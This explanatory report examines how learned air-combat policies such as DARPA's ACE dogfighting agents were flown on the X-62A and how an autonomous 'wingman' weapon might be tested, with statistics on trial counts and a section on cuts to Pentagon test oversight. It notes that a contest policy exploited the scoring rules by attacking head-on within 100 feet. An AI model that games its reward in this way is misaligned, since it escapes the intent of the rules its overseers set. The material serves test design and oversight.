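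Five wins in a row are weaker evidence than they look, because a policy that wins only 55 percent of its fights would win five straight about one time in 20. Banger was also learning. He lasted longer in each fight, and in the last one he survived the early passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight. A pilot with a week to practise against the same policy might have found a way to win, as Go players eventually did against KataGo.

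### Tactics that training rules forbid

Heron's policy turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed head-on, and veered away at the last moment. It sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). In training, American pilots may not normally pass within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on with guns. Those rules did not apply to the policy, which put Banger, who followed them at first, at a disadvantage.

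The rules exist mainly to prevent accidents, but they also make sense in combat. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. In the contest this risk carried no penalty, because the fight ended as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero. Pope and colleagues list only gunfire and flying too low as ways to lose health, not mid-air collisions. Training under that scoring favored flying as close as possible, since damage was greatest at 500 feet.

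Lockheed Martin's team ended up with a similar tactic. It trained three separate policies and a fourth that switched between them. One of the three was rewarded for getting behind the opponent, as pilots are taught to do. The other two specialised in shooting. Their reward did not depend on which way the opponent was facing, and both learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Two teams with different methods arrived at an attack that pilots avoid, which suggests that the contest's rules led to it.

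The finalists also made plainer mistakes. On the last day, one of the four crashed three times.

Pope and colleagues also found that their system was sensitive to small numerical differences. When they gave identical inputs to identical networks on two types of graphics processor, the outputs differed by about 0.000001. At 50 decisions a second, these differences grew until some wins became losses. The team suspected, but did not confirm, that the processors rounded numbers differently. They fixed the problem by cutting off the inputs at six decimal places and the actions at two, and training the policies on the shortened numbers. This removes most small differences, but two nearly equal values on either side of a cut-off will still be shortened to different numbers.

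Even with its weights frozen, the wingman may score differently on the aircraft's computer than it did on the developer's computers. Testers should therefore repeat at least part of the simulation on the hardware that will fly.

### An aircraft built for unproven software

Colonel Dan Javorsek, who then ran ACE, estimated after the contest that even a finished system would take about ten years to reach a combat jet. A test aircraft could carry one much sooner. DARPA had planned to fly the policies on small uncrewed aircraft first, but skipped that stage when the Air Force Test Pilot School upgraded the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that this saved a year or more.

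The X-62A already had a system to protect it from bad flight control software. According to the trade publication The Air Current, these "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. This is the Simplex architecture with a human as the last part of the backup.

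The policies flew inside several layers of protection:

| Layer | What it did |
|---|---|
| Training | Taught the policy to respect safety and training rules |
| Software linking the policy to the aircraft | Carried training rules, safety protocols and simulated weapons |
| Safety trips | Disconnected the policy near any of more than 200 limits |
| Pilots on board | Could disconnect the policy at any time |

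The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote the linking software and reports that its staff also used it to look for rule violations before a flight.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot for ACE. He told The Air Current that the team was handing an aircraft to "these completely unproven robots", yet had rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. That rating depended on the X-62A's safety trips and safety pilots, so it would not apply to the same policy in an aircraft without them. The wingman has no seat for a safety pilot, so its backup controller would have to fly the whole recovery and then bring the aircraft home.

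### The flights of December 2022

Learned policies flew the X-62A on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, the Air Force Research Laboratory reported. Policies from the ACE program flew dogfights, and policies from the laboratory's Autonomous Air Combat Operations program fought at ranges beyond what a pilot can see. Engineers could swap one program's software for the other's in minutes. They could also fly a policy, change it in response to the data and fly it again within hours.

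The aircraft was real, but the opponents and weapons were simulated. The flights could therefore expose errors in the simulator's model of the aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who had taken over ACE, said the team had no major problems but found "some differences" from the simulated results.

Hefron did not say how large they were. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied policies, gives an example without figures. Pilots on early flights found that the company's policy closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and they suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company reports that later flights were more precise and safer.

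The example is encouraging about the method, because people noticed bad behavior in flight and removed it by retraining. It is much less useful for accrediting a simulator, which requires a measured error for each quantity that matters. It also depended on a pilot in the aircraft who could feel that the approach was wrong, and the wingman would have nobody aboard to do this.

### How a new policy got into the air

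No single document sets out the whole clearance process, but official and company accounts agree on its general order:

1. Developers trained the policy in simulation against a changing set of opponents. Shield AI ran millions of dogfights a day.
2. They added limits that the early simulations had lacked. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Hefron explains that those simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure.
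3. They scored the policy. Shield AI expected its policies to win more than 90 percent of fights that they began with an advantage, and to die in fewer than 10 percent of those they began at a disadvantage. It also measured how smoothly they flew and how accurately they aimed.
4. The team tested whether the policy obeyed safety rules, such as avoiding the ground and other aircraft, and combat rules, such as having a clear line of fire. The Pentagon's summary, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes, describes these checks as a substitute until formal verification is available for such software.
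5. Engineers ran the policy on aircraft hardware on the ground.
6. The policy flew with safety pilots aboard. Shield AI lists limits that would end a fight, including an altitude below 10,000 feet and a separation of less than 1,000 feet.
7. Pilots and engineers reviewed the flight, changed the policy and began again.

Shield AI, which sells this kind of software, is the only source for the pass marks, the hardware test and the limits in flight. A 90 percent pass mark, like the wingman's win rate, also means little without a list of the opponents.

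Because the cycle was so fast, testing relied mostly on simulation. A developer that can simulate millions of fights a day can repeat a very large test overnight. Hardware on the ground usually has to run in real time, so one set can complete only 96 five-minute fights in eight hours. In the air there is time for only a handful. There were therefore far fewer chances to detect a fault that appears only on the real hardware, like the rounding differences in Lockheed Martin's policy.

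None of these steps certified the policy. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* that there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The Air Force had cleared an aircraft with strong safeguards to carry software that it could not certify. That is a sensible way to do research, but any program that wants to field the software will still face the certification problem.

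### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 piloted by a human. The team first had the policy defend, then attack, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, as seems likely, the two aircraft would have covered the remaining 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Even a good pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react, and the aircraft needs more time to turn. At that range, a safety pilot could do little about a sudden turn into the other aircraft. The team had to rely on the way it set up each pass, the policy's training and the automatic limits, which is presumably why it built up to the head-on passes and flew them last.

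The separation rules also changed the problem the policies were solving. Heron's winning attack in 2020 brought it within 100 feet of other aircraft, which would have ended the fight as a safety violation under Shield AI's 1,000-foot limit. The contest's 5–0 result is therefore not evidence of how well the policies that flew in 2023 would fight, even though both belong to the same program.

The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. DARPA added, in a video that Breaking Defense describes, that the X-62A never broke the human norms for safe flight. This is good evidence that learned policies can fly hard manoeuvres near another aircraft while keeping to rules. The evidence would be stronger with a count of the safety trips, which disconnect the policy automatically, because even a policy that was often disconnected this way could finish the campaign without a pilot's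 intervention.

### What 21 flights add up to

The project made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the project's flights. According to Aerospace America, it often made the changes overnight and loaded them while the X-62A was taxiing or in the air. Three companies supplied policies, APL supplied a fourth for comparison, and the team swapped versions throughout.

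This was an achievement for a research program, because flight software usually changes slowly. Each change needs a new safety review, and the safety trips let the team avoid most of that delay. But because the policies kept changing, the 21 flights cannot count as 21 trials of one system. A program seeking approval for the wingman would have to stop making changes at some point and restart its count of trials.

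Officials did not release the results of the dogfights, citing national security. Hefron said that asking who won does not capture "the nuance of the testing", which is fair, since the campaign's main purpose was to find out whether the policies could fly safely. But Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that in DARPA's work on crewed and uncrewed combat the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". That qualification is important because the way a test is structured can decide who wins. It is also unclear whether Kendall meant the flights or the simulations.

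The flights also covered only part of an engagement. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A had no real-world sensors and faced no opponents that did not cooperate. Set against the steps of an engagement, the September 2023 dogfights look like this:

| Step | In the dogfights | Left untested for a weapon like the wingman |
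|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | The policy did not rely on combat sensors, so its opponent's position presumably came over a data link | Lost, late and false tracks |
| Classify | The only opponent was a known F-16 | Telling hostile aircraft from friendly ones and airliners |
| Select | There was one target | Choosing among several tracks, or choosing none |
| Manoeuvre | Real aircraft, real opponent | Opponents who do not follow training rules |
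| Shoot | Simulated weapons | Whether real shots would hit |

Only the manoeuvring was fully live. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reports that the teams also had to work with a fixed set of inputs, actions and tasks. The Pentagon said that the policies complied with weapons engagement zones and clear lines of fire. That is compatible with only the manoeuvring being live, because software can check both from the positions of the aircraft. The Pentagon's statement means that the policy pointed its simulated gun only where the rules allowed. With one known opponent, the policy could not break the most important rule for the wingman, which is not to attack anyone else.

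### A safety filter in flight

In September 2024 engineers used the X-62A to test a gentler protection than the safety trips, a filter built on barrier functions that adjusted the commands for how fast the aircraft pitched and rolled. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

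Human pilots flew these tests, although the X-62A can fly under a learned policy. An adversarial pilot is a good stand-in for a policy in one respect, because the pilot deliberately tries to reach the limits. But a policy issuing 50 commands a second might reach them in ways no pilot would think of, and it might have learned to rely on the filter. Fourteen successes are too few to estimate how often the filter would fail, but they show that barrier functions can work on a fast jet with real delays and aerodynamics.

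### Measuring pilots' trust

ACE's stated aim was to build trust, and researchers also tried to measure it. At the University of Iowa, Air Force test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses. The work was part of an effort to learn how far pilots would let a policy handle the dogfight while they managed the wider battle. DARPA also used simulators to test trust in January 2023 and planned further flights in the X-62A to calibrate it.

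A pilot's physical responses can show distrust that a questionnaire misses, since a pilot who claims to trust the policy may still tense up when it turns the aircraft towards the ground. But these responses are ambiguous, because a calm pilot may have good reason to be calm or may not have noticed what the policy is doing.

DARPA's plan is to calibrate pilots' trust, which is useful when it rises and falls with the policy's reliability. To check whether it does, researchers would need policies whose reliability they already knew, perhaps including some with planted faults, and would have to see whether pilots trusted the worse ones less. Because this test requires knowing reliability first, trust cannot replace a measurement of it. It would be dangerous for a commander to trust the wingman policy's choice of targets just because it flew smoothly.

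Hefron found flying in the X-62A much like flying with a student, because an instructor cannot always guess a student's thoughts either. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that Kendall flew in the front seat on 2 May 2024. His flight showed that the Air Force was confident in its safety arrangements, but as a test of the learned policy it was only one more flight, which the team had spent weeks preparing for.

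### Adding sensors and missiles

DARPA's next program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), addresses several of the gaps ACE left. According to the test pilot's paper, it is meant to study air combat with several aircraft under "partial observability, concept drift and uncertainty". Partial observability means that a policy receives only what its sensors detect, so it has to act without complete information about where the other aircraft are. Concept drift means that conditions stop matching the training data, for example because an enemy has changed its tactics.

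Both would make a policy harder to test as well as to train. A policy with perfect information can choose an action from the current state alone. A policy with only a partial view of the battle also has to use earlier observations, so it can act differently in two engagements that look identical at one moment. Testers then have to cover sequences of observations rather than single states, and there are vastly more sequences.

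The Air Force planned to convert more F-16s into test aircraft under a program called VENOM. Unlike the one-off X-62A, these F-16s are to be in their operational configuration. A policy on such an aircraft could presumably take its tracks from a standard radar, which would expose errors that a data link hides, like those with the wingman's crossing targets. The safety case would need new work because the X-62A's safety trips are specific to that aircraft.

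In a project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School used the X-62A to test a policy on a different task, dodging missiles. Stickney reports in *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* that the policy flew more than 100 test points, and dates the milestone to February 2026. A computer simulated each missile launch, and the policy flew the aircraft to escape while safety pilots stood by. After each flight, engineers replayed the data in the simulator and sometimes loaded a corrected policy within hours.

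Students at the school wrote software to measure how closely the policy's behaviour in flight matched its behaviour in simulation. An accreditation authority needs this comparison, which is more valuable than another demonstration. Stickney reports that the match was consistent but gives no figures. The comparison covers only the aircraft and the policy, because the missiles were simulated even in the real flights.

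Missile evasion is still a good first use for a learned policy. It needs fast reactions, it doesn't involve choosing anyone to attack, and a mistake mostly endangers the aircraft itself.

### Collaborative combat aircraft

The closest real counterparts to the wingman are the U.S. Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. The Air Force announced the YFQ-42A's flight tests in August 2025.

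On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert shortly after take-off and was destroyed. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics and the Air Force investigated together and concluded that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the software, and technical authorities endorsed the changes, Defense One (2026) reported. Flights resumed after about six weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*.

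Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a learned policy was at fault. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* reports that Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force distinguishes flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft safely in the air, from mission autonomy, which directs what it does there. An autopilot is part of flight autonomy. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said this autopilot was a new high-performance design for the prototype.

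The crash is still relevant to learned weapons because runtime assurance depends on the conventional software underneath the policy working correctly. If the wingman's monitor took the aircraft's weight from a similar faulty calculation, it would predict a recovery that the aircraft could not fly and take over too late. An uncrewed aircraft also lacks the protection that the X-62A's pilots provided against that kind of error.

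The investigators could also trace the crash to one calculation and have the company correct it, which might not be possible with a learned policy. If a learned policy had commanded a fatal manoeuvre, engineers would have had to retrain it or add a limit, and then find out what else had changed.

Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the Air Force's decision to accept more risk in testing to reduce risk in operations. This is a good trade-off for uncrewed aircraft over empty desert, but it works best for faults that become obvious in flight, such as a wrong centre of gravity that causes a crash. A policy that would choose the wrong target can fly for months without a mishap if nobody gives it a choice of targets.

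### The first missile shots

The Air Force worked up to the first shot in stages. Testers first had aircraft carry inert missiles to check their handling, then used a simulated environment to check that an operator's commands reached the weapon correctly. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The target existed only as data. Air Force Times, citing an Air Force spokesperson, reported that the missile was inert.

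Anduril told TWZ, a defence news site, that its software received a target track and that a human operator then ordered the shot. The U.S. Air Force also emphasised that humans kept oversight of weapon release. The shot therefore tested the missile's release, the data links and the chain of command. Because the target was digital, nobody had to find out whether a track was really hostile, and there was no other aircraft to hit by mistake.

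Progress since then has been quick:

- In October an F-22 pilot gave high-level instructions to a YFQ-44A in flight, as Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports.
- In November several of the aircraft flew in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range under Shield AI's Hivemind software, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.
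- On 1 December came news that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, again at a digital target, in Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

It is unclear how much of this behaviour was learned. Shield AI says it uses reinforcement learning for Hivemind "where appropriate", which could mean for a whole tactic or a small part of one. This matters to testers because tactics that engineers wrote by hand can go through the older procedures.

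The Air Force is buying the aircraft while these tests continue. In June 2026, a month before the first missile shot, it awarded contracts for the first batch of aircraft and for mission autonomy software (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*).

With an operator choosing each target, the aircraft would count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and need no senior review. There will be pressure to remove the operator's choice. Kendall argued in 2023 that people are too slow to keep up with AI in air combat, and that "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". If the Air Force did remove it, the missile shots so far would be evidence that the aircraft can launch a missile on command, but not that it can decide when to launch one.

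## Sizing and running the operational test

The agency running the wingman's operational test must first decide how many engagements to fly. The weights are frozen, so every engagement is a trial of the same policy.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the claim is that the wingman shoots at a non-hostile aircraft in fewer than 1 percent of engagements. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, $n$ independent engagements would all pass without such a shot with probability $0.99^n$. Testers who want 95 percent confidence choose $n$ so that a weapon this bad would get through at most 5 percent of the time. For a claimed rate $p$,

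$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

This comes to roughly 3 divided by $p$. If the agency is willing to accept one failure, it needs over half as many trials again:

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The sample assurance case for the wingman claimed less than one wrongful shot in 10,000 engagements, which would take 29,956 trials without a failure.

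Live flying cannot supply this many trials. At ten sorties a week, 299 sorties would take about seven months and 2,995 would take nearly six years. DARPA's dogfighting project made 21 flights in ten months, and the F-35 was required to complete 64 simulator trials. If a program flew 60 live sorties with the wingman and none produced a wrongful shot, testers could claim only that the rate was below 4.9 percent.

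A test that allows no failures also rejects many good weapons. If the wingman's true failure rate were 0.5 percent, half what the claim allows, it would pass all 299 engagements only 22 percent of the time. The agency can make the test fairer by allowing a few failures, but it must then fly more engagements.

### What counts as one trial

An obvious economy is to fly several engagements per sortie. Sixty sorties with five engagements each make 300, just enough for the 1 percent claim. But engagements on one sortie share the same weather, the same opponents and the same radar, so if the wingman gets one right it will probably get the others right too. Statisticians correct for this with

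$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of engagements per sortie and $\rho$ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With $\rho = 0.2$, the 300 engagements are worth about 167, which supports a claim of 1.8 percent. Testers would have to assume a value for $\rho$, because they cannot work out how failures cluster when there have been none.

An engagement is also a poor test for a failure that could not have happened in it. When every aircraft within reach is hostile, the wingman cannot attack a friendly one by mistake. If four-fifths of the 300 engagements were like this, only 60 tested whether the wingman avoids attacking friendly aircraft.

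### Varying several conditions at once

Testers can learn more from each sortie with a designed experiment, which changes several conditions together according to a plan. Suppose they want to test five conditions: starting distance, altitude, number of opponents, jamming and message delay. With a high and a low setting for each, there are 32 combinations, and the testers fly each once. To find the effect of jamming, they compare the 16 sorties with jamming to the 16 without it. The other conditions balance out, so the same 32 sorties also give the effects of the other four. Changing one condition at a time would take 96 sorties for the same precision.

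The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.100, *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), requires test strategies to use "science-based test design", including statistical inference, which is a standard method.

Designed experiments are better at measuring average performance than at finding rare failures. Even common outcomes such as wins are hard to measure precisely with 32 sorties. If the wingman wins about half its engagements, the margin of error on the effect of jamming is about 35 percentage points. Testers can get more precise results by measuring, for example, how close a simulated missile came to its target, because a distance carries more information than a win or a loss.

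The method also relies on results changing smoothly between the tested settings, and with a learned policy they may not. Suppose the wingman passes 900 feet from the crewed fighter when messages are 0.2 seconds late, and 700 feet when they are 1.8 seconds late. A straight line between those results predicts 800 feet for a one-second delay, but the policy might use a different tactic for delays between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds and pass at 550 feet. Adding test points in the middle of the range would reveal this drop, but not a similar one at 1.4 seconds.

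The best remedy is probably to run the frozen policy in the simulator at very fine steps, find where its behaviour changes abruptly, and put live test points on both sides of each change. The testers then rely on the simulator only to choose where to test. They would still miss an abrupt change that occurs only in the real aircraft.

### Stopping early

In sequential testing, the agency checks the results as they arrive and stops once they are clear enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the theory during the Second World War while working on American munitions tests. The method works well for common outcomes. To tell whether the wingman wins 70 percent of engagements or only 50 percent, with a 5 percent risk of error either way, testers need about 62 engagements in a fixed-length test and roughly half as many, on average, in a sequential one.

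When failures are rare, however, sequential testing cannot speed up approval. If testers approved the wingman after 200 engagements without a failure, a weapon that fails in 1 percent of engagements would have a 13 percent chance of passing. To keep that chance to 5 percent, any stopping rule must require at least 299 engagements before approval.

Stopping a test early can save a lot of time on a bad weapon. Under a plan that allows one failure in 473 engagements, the agency can stop at the second failure. A wingman that fails 5 percent of the time would reach that point after 40 engagements on average.

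The agency has to fix the stopping rule in advance. Suppose it plans 299 engagements, sees one failure, and then continues to 473 because the table allows one failure in a test of that length. Either plan alone has a 5 percent risk of passing a weapon with a 1 percent failure rate, but allowing the agency to extend the test after a failure raises the risk to 7.6 percent. The order of engagements also matters, because a test that begins with the easy ones may stop before it reaches the hard ones.

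If the developers respond to a failure by retraining, the count starts again. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense suggests that programs plot failures over time on a growth curve to predict when a system will be good enough, but it cautions that most of these models do not account for changes in the environment. The curves suit machines whose faults engineers fix one at a time, whereas retraining a policy can fix one fault and introduce another.

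### Pooling simulated and live results

Testers can also use Bayesian statistics to combine simulation with live flights. They start with an estimate based on earlier evidence, called a prior, which can come from simulation, and update it as live flights produce results.

Suppose the wingman makes 2,000 wrongful shots in a million simulated engagements, a rate of 0.2 percent. If each simulated engagement counted as much as a live one, 60 live sorties could never change the answer. The testers therefore decide that the whole simulation is worth 500 live engagements, which at 0.2 percent means one failure. They then fly 60 live engagements and see none. The pooled estimate is

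$$\frac{1+0}{500+60} \approx 0.18\%,$$

and the testers can be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 0.53 percent, if the prior is sound. With the same 60 flights alone, they could claim only 4.9 percent.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from the simulator. Before any test flights, the prior would already have put the rate below 0.6 percent and so supported the 1 percent claim.

Now suppose the simulator is biased. Its recogniser makes too few mistakes, and the real rate of wrongful shots is 2 percent. There is a 30 percent chance that 60 live engagements would still contain no failure, and the testers would then report 0.18 percent, one-eleventh of the truth. If they discovered the bias and corrected the prior to ten failures in 500, the estimate would rise tenfold:

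| Evidence | Estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator taken at face value, no live failures | 0.18% | 0.53% |
| Simulator taken at face value, one live failure | 0.36% | 0.85% |
| Simulator corrected for bias, no live failures | 1.8% | 2.8% |

The second row is the most worrying because the pooled result still meets the 1 percent claim even though the wingman shot at the wrong aircraft in one of 60 live engagements.

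The figure of 500 is a judgement that testers cannot confirm by calculation. Some methods automatically give the simulator less weight when it disagrees with the live results, but 60 flights produce too few wrongful shots to reveal a disagreement. Pooling is safer for quantities that testers can measure many times on every flight, such as errors in track position. For rare failures, testers should publish the live-only limit beside the pooled one and show how the pooled limit changes when the simulation counts as 50 or 100 engagements instead of 500.

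### A rate for one mix of enemies

All these figures describe the mix of engagements that the testers chose. If they divide 300 engagements equally among ten enemy tactics and see no failures, they can claim a failure rate below 1 percent for that mix. For any single tactic they have only 30 trials, which support a claim of a failure rate below 9.5 percent. The higher limit is the relevant one once an enemy has found the tactic that works best. Supporting the 1 percent claim for each tactic separately would take 2,990 engagements.

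Air forces have always tested against imperfect copies of the enemy, but a human pilot can notice that something is wrong and change the plan. The uncrewed wingman's weights stay fixed until developers retrain it, so it can keep making the same mistake.

### Testing the operators

An operational test includes the people who will use the weapon. Under Manual 5000.100, the test strategy must include measures of their workload, situational awareness, trust in the system and "capacity for responsible use". An operator can report a light workload and high trust and still be unable to stop a wrongful shot. The Department of Defense acknowledges in the guidebook that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature.

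Testers could measure more directly whether operators understand the wingman by pausing a simulated engagement, asking the operator what the wingman will do next, and then letting it continue. They need to compare the score with a baseline, because if the wingman holds fire at 90 percent of the pauses, an operator who always answers "hold" will be right 90 percent of the time without understanding the wingman. The pauses just before it shoots are the informative ones.

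Testers have to create errors to find out whether operators notice them. The guidebook describes test software that can alter sensor readings and inject faults during a run, and a team could use it to label a friendly aircraft hostile. Operators will probably do better in such a test than in service, because they expect trouble. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. An operator who has watched the wingman choose correctly for three months is closer to the second situation.

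The operator has to notice an error early enough to stop the shot. Suppose the wingman displays its chosen target four seconds before firing. An operator who needs 2.5 seconds to notice a mistake and one second to decide leaves half a second for the command to reach the aircraft. If the same person supervises four wingmen and looks at each display for two seconds in turn, a wrong choice may go unseen for six seconds, which is longer than the four seconds available.

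Testers should combine these measurements into one figure, the share of dangerous errors that operators stop in time. If operators notice 70 of 100 planted errors but stop only 40 before launch, supervision reduces wrongful shots by 40 percent, for example from a rate of one in 1,000 to about one in 1,700. Testers should also count the good shots that operators stop by mistake. The share of errors stopped in time also matters for approval, because two of the exemptions from senior review require an operator's supervision, and a working stop button is weak evidence that the operator can use it in time.

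### Permission one task at a time

Under task-based certification, the wingman would earn its permissions one at a time, as a trainee pilot does. In the guidebook's version, testers set measures for each task instead of passing or failing the system on a list of technical requirements. The wingman might progress like this:

| Permission | What testers check first |
|---|---|
| Fly unarmed beside the crewed fighter | It keeps its distance and returns when recalled |
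| Track aircraft and suggest targets | Its suggestions are right when testers know who is who |
| Fire at targets that the pilot picks | It obeys the firing rule and stops when told |
| Choose targets in a closed area | It leaves planted friendly tracks alone |
| Choose targets in shared airspace | It does the same among airliners and allied aircraft |

With this approach, each stage can supply evidence for the next. While the pilot picks the targets, the wingman's computer can record which track the policy would have attacked. A squadron could collect thousands of these decisions in ordinary training flights, far more than any test budget would pay for. They are only partial evidence, because the engagement follows the pilot's choice and nobody sees what would have happened under the policy's.

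The main objection is that passing a human test is weaker evidence of competence for a machine than for a person. Examiners can generalise from a few check flights by a person because they have background knowledge about people that they lack about machines. A policy might leave friendly aircraft alone in 300 test engagements, then attack one that approaches from an unfamiliar angle. The Department of Defense acknowledges this problem, noting that using human performance standards assumes they are relevant to autonomous systems, "which may not always be the case".

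In some ways, though, a machine is easier to test than a person. Testers can run the same frozen policy thousands of times without fatigue or memory of earlier trials affecting the results. A result for one wingman also applies to every aircraft with the same weights and hardware, whereas each human pilot in a squadron would need a separate test. The disadvantage of identical copies is that they all have the same flaws.

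The objection is therefore a reason to test each task far more heavily than an examiner would test a person, and to vary it more. This removes much of the saving, because supporting a claim of a failure rate below 1 percent on each of five tasks takes 1,495 engagements without a failure. Passing the tasks separately also doesn't show that the wingman can combine them. The guidebook also recommends letting certification standards evolve with the technology. That is sensible when testers learn to measure something better, but it would also let a program lower a standard that its system can't meet.

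### Failures in recent trials

Recent trials of autonomous systems have exposed more basic faults. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and that another company's boat had hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A source told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error. In November, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen uncrewed boats using Anduril's software had failed during a Navy exercise in May. In April 2026, an autopilot miscalculation destroyed a YFQ-42A.

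None of these failures is known to involve a learned policy, but they affect the size of the test. Faults in communications, autopilots and towing arrangements rarely appear in a simulator unless it was built to include them, so a program must use some of its live sorties to find them. If it has 60 sorties and the first 20 end in such faults, only 40 remain to test the policy, enough to support a claim of 7.2 percent.

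### The office that checks the tests

The military services' test agencies run the operational tests, and DOT&E checks whether the test plans can support the agencies' conclusions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, gave the example of helping the services "design a sample of flight tests" that they could afford.

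Defense Secretary Hegseth's memorandum of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cut the office to a maximum of 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days. The office then had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense. By January 2026 the number of posts had recovered to 45. The air warfare team, which would presumably oversee a weapon like the wingman, went from 14 posts to four and then up to six, GAO found.

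Hegseth justified the change by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon added in a press statement that the change would return the office to the oversight role Congress intended and place more trust in the services. Hegseth later described his wider acquisition reforms as an attempt to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

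The Pentagon's case has some support outside the administration. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office had grown in scope over the years and could be burdensome, and that scaling it back "might make some sense". But he valued its part in planning tests and its contractors' skill. The Pentagon may also have had another motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, helped trigger the cuts.

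The effects of the cuts on oversight are clearer than the motives for them. The number of programs on the office's list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some left because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. Military Times reported that only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programs were on the list in February 2026. The reorganisation closed the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies. It also left gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, including the jamming and false radar echoes that an enemy would use against the wingman. Staff lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts constrain the depth and breadth of oversight. It did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a serious fault because of the cuts, and DOT&E says in its annual report that it continued to ensure adequate testing.

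The office may soon have less money. The Pentagon requested $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal 2027, down from $336.1 million in 2026, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The planned total for research, development and testing would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion, so this account's share of every $1,000 would fall from $1.60 to 33 cents. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties. In an August letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that the Pentagon was not meeting the act's requirements and asked for the analysis behind the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

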